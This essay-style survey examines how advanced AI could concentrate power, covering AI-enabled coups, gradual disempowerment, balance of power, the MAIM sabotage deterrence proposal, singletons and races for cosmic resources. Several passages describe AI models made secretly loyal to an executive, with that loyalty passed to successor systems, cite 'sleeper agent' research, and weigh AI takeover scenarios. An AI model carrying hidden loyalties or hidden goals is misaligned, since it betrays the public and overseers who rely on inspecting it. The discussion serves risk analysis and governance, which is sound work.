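Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, the dictator falls. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check even in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion and weapons development, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They calculate that if such systems were as efficient as a human brain by 2030, one AI project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people.

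A leader could make this workforce loyal to himself. The report describes a scenario in which a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey his orders. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so they would carry out an illegal order in some situations. The head of state may at first only want an obedient army, and realize later that he could use it to stage a coup.

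Slow military adoption is a strong objection to this scenario. As a company commander in the US military, Jake Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is offline and needs a crew. It also replaces old technology slowly. Its nuclear command system, for example, used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

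Steckler is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, so only part of his argument applies to a human coup. A head of state already has lawful authority over the armed forces and can order them to adopt AI. He also doesn't need to automate the whole military, since Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. But Steckler's facts affect whether a few robot battalions could do that. As long as most tanks and aircraft have human crews, the ruler must still persuade or frighten those crews into standing aside. The danger becomes much greater once the military is so automated that human crews can no longer stop him.

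Loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems used in the government and the army. Researchers have built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The plan would fail if any inspection exposed the secret. Forethought proposes independent audits of the models, their training data and the code used to train them. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty would not extend to the whole army. These protections would help less if the company were so far ahead that no outside inspector could understand its systems.

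The third danger is that a few executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves, perhaps for security reasons. They would then have far better advice on strategy, propaganda and constitutional loopholes than the courts, legislators and voters who would need to stop them. This advantage shrinks if other companies have systems nearly as good, and the authors agree that the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project. They still consider it serious with several similar companies, because executives or senior officials could use their positions to seize power.

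A coup in one country would not by itself produce a single ruler of the world, since other governments would still hold power. But the two Forethought arguments support each other. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from spreading their technology, which a democracy might be unwilling or unable to do. A group that had seized the government and automated it would find this much easier. The coup could provide the coordination that Davidson's growth argument depends on, and economic dominance could then extend the coup's effects to the rest of the world.

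### Company leaders and heads of government

Cotra describes how a company might become stronger than the state that regulates it. Countries will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other AI. If one company's systems became far better than any others, the police and the army would have to rely on that company for protection, including protection against its own products. Those systems might be loyal to the company rather than the government. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

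One way to prevent this is to keep several companies at about the same level, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe. She prefers rules that would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check that they complied.

A reader of Cotra's essay objected that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or partly, and control what their systems are trained to do. This is a good argument against a company taking power, but not against power becoming concentrated, because the government would then control the systems she is worried about.

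Stefan Torges, who writes for Forethought, gives estimates that fit this objection. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23%. Heads of government account for most of this figure. Torges thinks the likeliest ways for it to happen are that an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or that a democracy's leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it. An alliance between the company and the government is more dangerous because it removes that obstacle.

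The 23% is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and AI systems reliably doing what the people who control them intend. If there were a 50% chance of both happening, this part of the risk would be 11.5%. Torges reached the figure by combining his intuitions with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, and he gives wide ranges around it. The other 77% includes outcomes where a larger ruling class controls everything, so it isn't the chance of a plural order. But rule by the small group that the 23% covers would be very bad for trade. In Forethought's auction model, if bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, even 24 rulers with independent values would give an expected share of only about 0.24%.

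### When rulers no longer need the public

Power could also become concentrated while every law remained in force. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but is giving his personal views, argues in his essay *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that political power has always rested on labour. A state needs people to fight, keep order, run its offices and pay taxes, so rulers have had to bargain with large numbers of them. If machines fight and govern, and data centres produce the revenue, that need may disappear, and people could lose their bargaining power even if they still vote.

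Some writers call a version of this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil. A government that depends on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them than one that depends on taxes from their work. AI could put many more governments in that position.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond the state. It claims that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI becomes cheaper and better, competition pushes every organisation to use fewer people, and those that refuse lose out. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation could use some of their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, making such laws harder to pass. All of this can happen without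 anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

Owning capital would matter more as wages shrank in importance. People who own nothing can now save from their wages and acquire capital. Without wages they would have nothing to invest, while existing owners could keep reinvesting their returns. Even among owners, differences in how much they reinvest would compound. Suppose two people have equal fortunes and earn 10% a year, but one reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other half. After 50 years the first is about 6.5 times as rich. If AI raised the return to 100% a year, the first would be more than 10 times as rich after only 10 years. Taxes could prevent this, but the people who owed them would have growing influence over whether they passed.

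Hadshar describes where this might lead in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and researches global problems. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. Her 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* shows that the world is far from this now. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

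AI might instead strengthen the public. Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a good scenario in which it spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. Citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims, compare them with earlier statements and hold the politicians to their word. Few voters now have the time and expertise to do this themselves. Page also describes a bad scenario that resembles the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*.

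Better-informed voters could do a lot while governments still depended on them. For example, they might demand a share in the ownership of AI companies before their labour lost its value. Knowledge would help them less afterwards. A citizen who can prove that a minister lied still needs a court, an election or a strike to act on it, and the argument about labour is that these could lose their force. Page's scenario therefore gives more reason to think that people could prevent the change than that they could reverse it.

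The gradual arguments also do not show that power will end up in one place. Competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so it could continue among dozens of rival states and thousands of companies that no longer depend on the public. A ruler with no competitors would be under less pressure to replace people with machines. Ordinary people might lose everything they could bargain with even if power remained divided among governments and the owners of capital. Correct values would then need support from some of those governments or owners.

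## The view that power will stay divided

Governments and owners of capital can support correct values only if no rival overpowers them first. Experts disagree about how likely a rival is to do so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans in almost every field) will be able to overpower everyone else. It also describes a "replacement doctrine", which predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without letting any one actor prevail over all others. The economist Robin Hanson fits neither doctrine neatly, because he expects AI to make the world economy grow extremely fast but power to remain spread across many owners and countries.

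### Why one project may not pull far ahead

In 2008 Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, on a blog they shared, and they later collected the exchange in a book. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve its own design and quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined, an event they called "foom".

Hanson answers that software improves through many small advances, which their inventors sell and others copy. He compares imagining that one project could invent superintelligence to imagining, in the year 1000, that one blacksmith could forge "industry". To foom, a small project would have to improve its software faster than all its competitors combined, even though they have far more resources and are working on the same problems. Selling its discoveries would give away its lead, but keeping them secret would lose it the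 income to pay for further work.

In a blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson argued that if AI research advanced in unusually big jumps, a few machine-learning papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. In most disciplines, papers' citation counts follow the same curve when measured relative to the average for their field and year. Hanson expected machine learning to follow it too, but he reported no figures. He conceded in a later note that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same curve, however large its jumps.

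Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded everything people knew about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how common large earthquakes are, though two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. A reader of the post brought up the atomic bomb, since many of the improvements behind it did nothing individually to increase the largest possible nuclear explosion but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. Hanson himself lists nuclear weapons and the origin of humans among the rare big jumps. These exceptions are worrying because a single weapon that nobody could counter might end a balance of power.

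In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson puts the chance of a lone AI system taking over at much less than 1%. Such a system would need an advance that was unusually large, improved abilities of nearly every kind and stayed secret inside one project for a long time. His estimate also depends on his view that the system's goals would be unlikely to change radically without its owners noticing. A government could use an obedient AI to get ahead without such a change, so the estimate applies less to human bids for power.

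Language models provide some evidence for both men's views. *Foom Update* (2022) points out that these models had done almost nothing to improve themselves, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. Hanson called this weak evidence against a runaway leader. But the models had acquired a wide range of skills despite fairly simple designs, whereas he had expected broad ability to require a vast number of separately perfected parts. Simple designs make a sudden jump more likely, but also easier for rivals to copy.

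Hanson's own growth forecast is more of a problem for his view. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he says that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and that AI could cut this to a few months or less. He notes that large parts of the world grew together in earlier revolutions. Today, a country a year ahead on the same growth path is about 5% richer. If output doubled every three months, the same lead would make it sixteen times as rich. Small innovations would therefore keep power divided in the future he describes only if they spread much faster than they do now.

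### How weaker states respond

States that fall behind can also act against the leader. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so each must ensure its own survival, and a state that becomes much stronger than the others alarms them. The weaker states may build up their economies and armies, which Waltz called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. They also copy the leader's successful weapons and methods. On this account, a balance of power can emerge even if nobody wants one, as long as each state wants to survive.

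Later writers doubted that states balance against power so reliably. Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, not strength alone, so a strong country that seems harmless may attract allies. Randall Schweller pointed out that some states join the stronger side to share in its gains, and that governments divided at home may fail to respond to a danger they can see. William Wohlforth argued after the Cold War that the American lead was too large for any likely coalition to match. If he was right, balancing has to start before the leader is too far ahead.

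The requirements for balancing are fairly clear. Other states must notice the leader's rise, agree that it threatens them, and act rather than leave the work to others. They must then have their forces ready before the leader can defeat them. If all this takes three years, a leader whose strength doubles every 30 years will be 7% stronger by the end, while one whose strength doubles every year will be eight times as strong.

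AI could speed up the response too, if the weaker states had systems nearly as good as the leader's. Their intelligence agencies could spot a threat sooner and their factories could produce weapons faster. Votes in parliament and decisions about whether to trust an ally would be harder to speed up. The leader would also need time to build and field whatever its AI designed. Balancing is therefore most likely to fail if the leader's advantage is in software it can deploy within days, while its opponents need ships and aircraft to respond.

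### From an AI lead to conquest

Even if other countries fail to counterbalance the leader, it must still turn its lead into control over them. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a demanding test. An advantage is decisive only if its holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, can keep developing its own, and would plausibly be willing to do what this requires. In the early Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before that changed, but President Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people who would die. The Soviet Union then built its own bombers and missiles.

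To conquer a nuclear-armed state today, the leader would have to prevent retaliation. It could try to kill the people who would order it, destroy the weapons before anyone launched them, or protect itself with shelters and missile defences. Suppose, for illustration, that its target has 200 hidden warheads and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is still 87%. If missile defences stop nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 18%. These calculations assume that each warhead's fate is independent, but a cyberattack that shut down the whole command system could disable all 200 at once. A state is therefore safer if its submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft don't share a weak point.

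AI might still defeat such precautions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, mention sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and missile defences that stop any counterattack. They also describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state uses cyberweapons or drones to subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact. The rivals might keep their territory but lose most of their influence. Even a deterrent that protects a country from invasion may not protect its share of space, because few governments could credibly threaten nuclear war over a distant galaxy.

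Pimpale lists eight possible routes to a decisive advantage, including a strike on nuclear forces, drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberweapons and control of industry. He explains how to judge each route but leaves the verdicts to later instalments. He does argue that a decisive advantage is less likely if AI takes months or years to become strongly superintelligent, because several projects could then advance together.

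The leader is also vulnerable because it depends on other countries for advanced chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) judge the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. This gives other countries some leverage until the leader can make its own chips. Hendrycks and his earlier co-authors recommend that the United States build up its own chipmaking capacity, which would help it in a crisis over Taiwan but weaken one of the checks on its power.

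### Sabotaging a runaway project

A rival that can't catch up might be able to stop the leader's project instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Any state that tried to monopolize superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin by spying on developers, then secretly tamper with training runs or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants and, as a last resort, missile strikes.

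Such projects are hard to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Under the proposal, states would try to keep sabotage from turning into war by making clear in advance which steps they would take, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services. The proposal is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation by themselves.

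In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth *V*, the project costs *C* and sabotage works with probability *s*. Trying is then worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *C*, while not trying is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if *C* is greater than (1 − *s*)*V*. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, the threat deters only if the project costs more than a tenth of what world dominance is worth to the state.

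Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that pressed on regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others how serious the danger was. Sabotage could also keep power divided even if it deterred no one, but only if it succeeded every time. If each attempt at dominance has a 10% chance of getting past the saboteurs, seven attempts give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds.

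Rivals must also recognise a dangerous project before it is finished. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are much easier to observe than better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly for this reason. A government may miss such an advance and respond too late, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Either side would have a reason to strike first if it expected the other to attack.

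The time available to act is also disputed. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that any scheme of this kind assumes other states can detect some stage of AI progress and stop it before it leads to systems smarter than humans.

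In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts MAIM for several reasons, one of which favours divided power. He and Oscar Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so perhaps neither can gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. Even they expect MAIM to hold off dangerous projects only for some years, until states can verify one another's promises. MAIM might therefore prevent an early takeover but not keep power divided long enough for the parties to settle who owns what in space.

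### Checks inside the leading country

Balancing and deterrence protect governments from one another, but they don't protect citizens from their own ruler. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers to AI. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and calls for institutions that let all four check one another. It claims only that these systems already influence society much as institutions do, not that they are persons. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little to countries where one party already controls the courts and the army.

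A court ruling against a president has force only if officials and soldiers obey it. Separate armed services are also a check on power, because one commander can resist a coup that another supports. The obedient robots in Forethought's coup scenario would weaken both checks. But the army and the navy could still check each other if each had its own robots and no one person could command both.

Competition between companies is a check on power that depends less on workers. A company with good AI of its own can help legislators examine a rival's systems, and it can refuse to sell to people planning a coup. Automation may strengthen such a company by making its models and chips more valuable. But a government that could seize every AI company would remove this check. Shareholders are a weaker check. They can vote to dismiss a chief executive who is plotting against the state, but someone has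 to lock him out of the company's systems, and the vote may have no effect if he has replaced the staff with AI that obeys only him.

AI systems could check an illegal seizure of power by refusing to help with it, as reluctant soldiers and officials do now. This check doesn't depend on human labour, but a ruler who can retrain the systems can remove the refusal, and one who controls the legislature can make the seizure legal. Somebody outside the ruler's control therefore has to decide what the systems learn and when anyone may change them.

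Hanson is less worried about internal coups. He expects some future AI ventures to suffer something similar, but thinks humanity as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the world economy. This argument offers little reassurance about a coup in a country that produces a quarter of world output.

### Several governments, but how many value systems?

Suppose three great powers survive because none can safely attack the others. If each has a single ruler, and bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, Forethought's auction model gives an expected share of about 0.03%. With all nine of today's nuclear-armed states under separate rulers, the figure would be only 0.09%. But if each of the three powers had a thousand owners with independent values who could trade freely, the expected share would be about 23%.

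The trade argument therefore requires more than the survival of several states. People inside them must also keep enough property and freedom to act on values their governments don't share, and be able to trade across borders. Hanson's world of many competing owners might allow this, but a world held in balance by the threat of sabotage might not, because a government that feared foreign spies would have good reason to watch its citizens closely and centralize control of AI research.

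## The view that a single authority could serve plural values better than rivalry

A single authority with no rivals to fear could in principle leave people freer to act on their own values than governments that fear one another would. Some writers therefore doubt that rival armies are needed for a plural order, in which powerholders with different values keep secure shares of resources. Others accept that a single ruler would be dangerous but expect open competition to be worse.

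### Secure property without rival armies

A singleton may govern very little. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that only guarantees security, or carries out a few other basic tasks of government, and that people hardly notice in daily life. It might increase diversity among people if that served its goals. He also describes a singleton with no central office, only a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can detect cheats, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone.

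A single authority could be a minimal enforcer that protects every owner's claims in space. In the Milky Way bargain, the utilitarians must be able to keep the galaxies they buy and use them as they like. They could rely on either their own army or a court that nobody can defy. The court is probably better for small groups. A movement with a millionth of the world's wealth could never defend itself against a great power, but it could own property under a law that the great power also had to obey. Most homeowners today rely on the law in the same way, since they couldn't defend their houses against a determined gang. Forethought's auction model fits this view because its result depends on the number of independent owners, not the number of armies.

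One authority could also outlaw threats. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares deeply about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with correct values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing. If bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future, even if this used only a small fraction of all resources. Rival states have no common court to stop such threats. But Forethought is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable.

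### What binds the enforcer

An authority strong enough to protect everyone's property is also strong enough to take it. In a world of many states, an owner who fears confiscation can move abroad, and a badly governed state may lose ground to its competitors, face invasion or learn from more successful neighbours. Bostrom acknowledges that none of these protections would work against a singleton that went bad. He suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to reduce the danger, but that variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it.

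A constitution could require several independent bodies to agree before the rules changed. If machines enforced the rules, owners' security would depend on who could change the machines' instructions. If nobody could, owners would be safe from later rulers but stuck with every mistake in the original rules, such as a definition of a person that left out digital minds. If a legislature could change the instructions by simple majority, minorities would have little protection. Also requiring the consent of the group affected would protect minorities better, but it would let any affected group block reforms it disliked.

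A majority can also do great damage without taking anyone's property. Forethought points out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods that money can buy. People who want these drugs keep their money but can't legally spend it on what they value most. Similarly, a majority that found digital minds repellent could ban them everywhere, which would make the utilitarians' galaxies almost worthless to them. If power were divided among independent states, a ban in one state would not apply in the others. Forethought also notes that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to their social group, so voters may not even feel strongly about what they forbid.

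A single authority could let people do whatever they like as long as they harm nobody else, but its role would be hard to keep that limited. Everyone might have an AI system that could build any kind of planet for its owner but would refuse to build a weapon for use against someone else's. The authority would have to decide who counts as somebody else. If a person filled her planet with minds that suffer, then under most moral views the authority should stop her. To do that, it would need to inspect private planets and decide which minds can suffer and how much. It could use the same powers to ban things the majority merely dislikes, and minorities would still depend on the people or machines that interpret its rules.

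If a single authority arose from a sudden technological lead rather than an agreement, minorities would have no chance to demand guarantees beforehand, and their treatment would depend almost entirely on the winner's character.

### The character of a ruler

Some people think even an absolute ruler would probably govern well. They argue that past rulers were cruel largely because they were insecure, greedy or badly informed. A king who lost his throne often risked death or torture for himself and his family. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. In the late 1950s, a Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed.

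A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or fear a revolt, and he could get an honest answer whenever he asked for one. He could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. Optimists about such a ruler believe that most people are at least mildly kind when they feel safe, and that centuries of security and frank criticism would make them kinder. One of them personally estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler, and a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person takes power. This optimist would still prefer a small cooperative group, because it would be less likely to leave someone exceptionally bad in full control.

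MacAskill is more pessimistic because he expects the struggle for power to select for bad character, so that anyone who becomes a global dictator is likely to be unusually manipulative or sadistic. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* describes four relevant traits. Machiavellian people deceive and manipulate others to get what they want. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and impulsive and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain.

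Even rare traits could become common among rulers. If one person in 100 has these traits to a dangerous degree and is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power, about 17% of the people who seize power would be dangerous. If they were 100 times as likely, about half would be. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues more generally that only someone with fairly bad values would seize power, so anyone who has done so probably has much worse values than the average person. This argument applies much less to someone chosen by lot.

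Taylor (2021) draws a similar contrast with hereditary monarchy in *How to stop psychopaths and narcissists from winning positions of power*. Kings and lords often lacked the ability or moral sense to use power well, but they had inherited it, whereas modern positions of power seem to attract ruthless people. This is an opinion article, and the impression may not hold for every route to power. A takeover that relied on AI might require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight than past coups, so it could favour a different kind of person. That person would still have to be willing to take control from everyone else without their consent.

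Psychological research gives only indirect support to either side. According to *What is malevolence?*, malevolent traits vary by degree, tend to occur together, can be hard to recognise and are compatible with moral convictions. This last point is a problem for the optimists, because a vengeful ruler may sincerely believe that his enemies deserve to suffer, and feeling safe would not necessarily change his mind. The optimists can reply that most people treat their children and pets well when life is easy, but those people live among neighbours who can object and police who can intervene. No one has observed how absolute power affects a person who has no risk of losing it, because nobody has ever been in that position.

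Even a kind ruler might not make trade possible. The optimistic forecast counts an outcome as good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it. A generous easygoer could achieve that and still leave every distant galaxy empty. To make trade possible, he would have to give up some of his power by granting other people claims he could not take back. The optimists expect that most rulers, after long reflection, would come to favour everyone's freedom and wellbeing while keeping a large reserve for their own projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who reflect separately to end up with different values. If they are right, a ruler could become much kinder over the centuries and still never adopt correct values.

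### What a race for resources would waste

Rivalry has costs of its own, which a simple contest can illustrate. Two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, whose value is 1. Each can spend some of what it owns on the race, and the second galaxy is then divided in proportion to spending. If *a* is the first party's spending and *b* is the second's, the first party ends up with:

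(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If both spend 0.1, they share the prize equally and each ends up with 0.9. But if one raises its spending to 0.2, it gets two-thirds of the prize and ends up with about 0.97, which gives the other reason to spend more as well. Neither can gain from a further change when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1, and since the parties are identical, each spends 0.25. Each still gets half the prize but ends up with only 0.75, compared with 1.0 if they had agreed to divide it without a race.

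A race wastes more when it has more competitors. If ten parties each own a tenth of the first galaxy, each spends 0.09 of a galaxy's worth of resources on the race and ends up with 0.11, compared with 0.2 under an agreement. Together they use up resources worth 90% of the prize. Having more powerholders, as Forethought recommends, could therefore turn out badly without some way to prevent a race.

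The usual reply is that parties intelligent enough to settle other galaxies would foresee this and negotiate, since both would prefer 1.0 to 0.75 and neither wants the race for its own sake. This is a good reason to expect less waste, but negotiation may not give both sides equal shares. Suppose one party can credibly threaten to race and the other is too cautious or too altruistic to burn resources in return. If talks failed, the reckless party could take the whole second galaxy using very few resources and end up with almost 1.5, while the cautious one would keep 0.5. Any deal would have to give the reckless party at least what it could get by racing, so it would end up with about three times as much as the cautious one. A group with correct values could therefore lose most of its share even if nothing were wasted. A common authority could protect that group by forbidding the race, provided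 it could enforce the split.

The amount of waste also depends on how much the parties can spend. If the prize were worth 1,000 instead of 1, both would spend everything they owned, and each would then receive 500. An agreement would have left each with 500.5, so the race would waste only 0.1% of what they could have had. A single race for an enormous prize wastes little because the parties start with so little to spend. The losses become serious if each winner spends what it has just won on the race for the next galaxy.

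### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes such a repeated race. Colonists send small starships, or "seeds", to "oases" such as stars, where they build up resources and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonists start with varied values, or their values change over time, and the process lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to take over the frontier.

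Suppose a colony at the frontier launches *N* seeds and only one in *A* survives the journey. On average, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies. If this number is above 1, some of its descendants can launch sooner or fly farther and still replace themselves despite heavier losses. They will pull ahead of the others, including colonists who stop to build lasting civilisations, and the frontier will speed up until *N*/*A* equals 1 there. If 999 in every 1,000 seeds die on the way, each frontier colony must then launch a thousand to found one successor.

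Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched, because resources that support only slow growth would remain. But colonists behind the frontier who kept their ancestors' values would hurry to catch up rather than settle and use those resources. The model leaves open whether colonies could agree on property rights or coordinate in other ways. Hanson (2008) later says that how careful or greedy colonists become depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

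That coordination would probably have to begin before anyone leaves. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange about the model, Wei Dai agreed that nearby colonists would have to enforce the rules. Hanson replied that unregulated colonists already travel at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch someone who gets ahead grow roughly exponentially with the lead. An authority that existed only at the start might therefore achieve more than a permanent one that tried to catch offenders, if it could make every departing ship obey the agreed rules.

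The race may also be less wasteful than Hanson expected. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. If colonists instead launched long-range probes at distant galaxies, there would be few generations and the launches would need only limited resources. Extra speed also soon stops being worth the energy. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy but makes a ship less than 1% faster. The race could still be wasteful if competitors used resources to build more ships or armed escorts.

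### Values that only expand

Negotiation works only with parties that would rather not waste resources. Philosophers sometimes imagine "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and no deal could persuade it to stop because it values nothing else.

But locusts might not have much of an advantage. A civilisation that wanted happy lives could expand as they do and start creating those lives only once its ships had nowhere further to go. Its ships would need to carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. After the locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the other civilisation would be only a hundredth of a light year behind. The gap could not grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach. Digital error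 correction could keep the instructions intact for billions of years.

Groups with moral limits would find it harder to keep up with rivals that will do anything to expand. If the fastest way to expand involved creating minds that suffered, people who cared about suffering would have to fall behind or give up part of what they were trying to achieve. People with scruples about lying might lose allies to rivals without them, and a society that had to protect fragile biological humans would have a weakness its opponents lacked. Competition might also change values gradually. Groups that came to enjoy power for its own sake could have a small advantage over groups that saw it only as a means, and that advantage could grow over many generations.

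A world of locusts might have some value, since building starships takes intelligence, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. But nobody knows whether such minds are conscious, and this world could also contain a great deal of suffering.

The direct solution is to ban the creation of locusts. A singleton could impose the ban everywhere, while independent powers would need a treaty that covered all of them. Either way, somebody must decide which values are too dangerous to allow, and that decision could hurt the people whom trade is supposed to help. Total utilitarians also want every galaxy they can reach and have good reason to expand quickly, so a frightened majority might treat them as locusts. A limit on how fast anyone may expand would at least apply to everyone equally and would not require judging people's motives.

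If millions of people had AI that could invent new weapons, one of them might be enough to ruin the future, and defenders would need an answer to every kind of attack. Preventing this might require close surveillance of every laboratory and data centre, and whoever ran the surveillance could in practice become a single authority. Several parties might instead run it together, using encrypted records and AI inspectors that reveal only whether someone is building a forbidden weapon. Nobody has shown that such a system would work, but it could provide some of the security of a single authority without giving one party control of all the information collected.

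### Moral reflection under competition

Rivalry could also make it harder for people to discover correct values. Rival groups may use AI to make their messages as persuasive as possible, whether or not they are true. A group that stopped to question its own beliefs might lose supporters to one that didn't. Public argument seems to have produced moral progress in the past, but nobody understands well how it did so, and it may stop working once AI can out-argue nearly everyone. A single authority could restrict manipulative AI and give people centuries to think without losing ground to rivals.

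MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion, because a dictator does not have to defend his views to anyone. Moral progress seems to have gone better historically where power was divided, which appears to support him. People who worry about AI persuasion accept this but doubt the pattern will continue. A sufficiently wise ruler could use AI to help set up new ways to test moral ideas, but nobody could force an unwise one to do the same. A democratic singleton with strong protection for dissent would depend less on having a wise ruler, because its citizens could still challenge their leaders' values. It would also have to stop its government from using persuasive AI on voters.

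## How far ahead the leading AI powers are now

A technological lead could produce a single ruler only if it were large and lasting, while Hanson's view requires rivals to catch up quickly. Several organisations now measure the gap between leaders and followers. Most of their 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models, and the best models anyone can download, about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The United States also has roughly nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

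### The gap between companies

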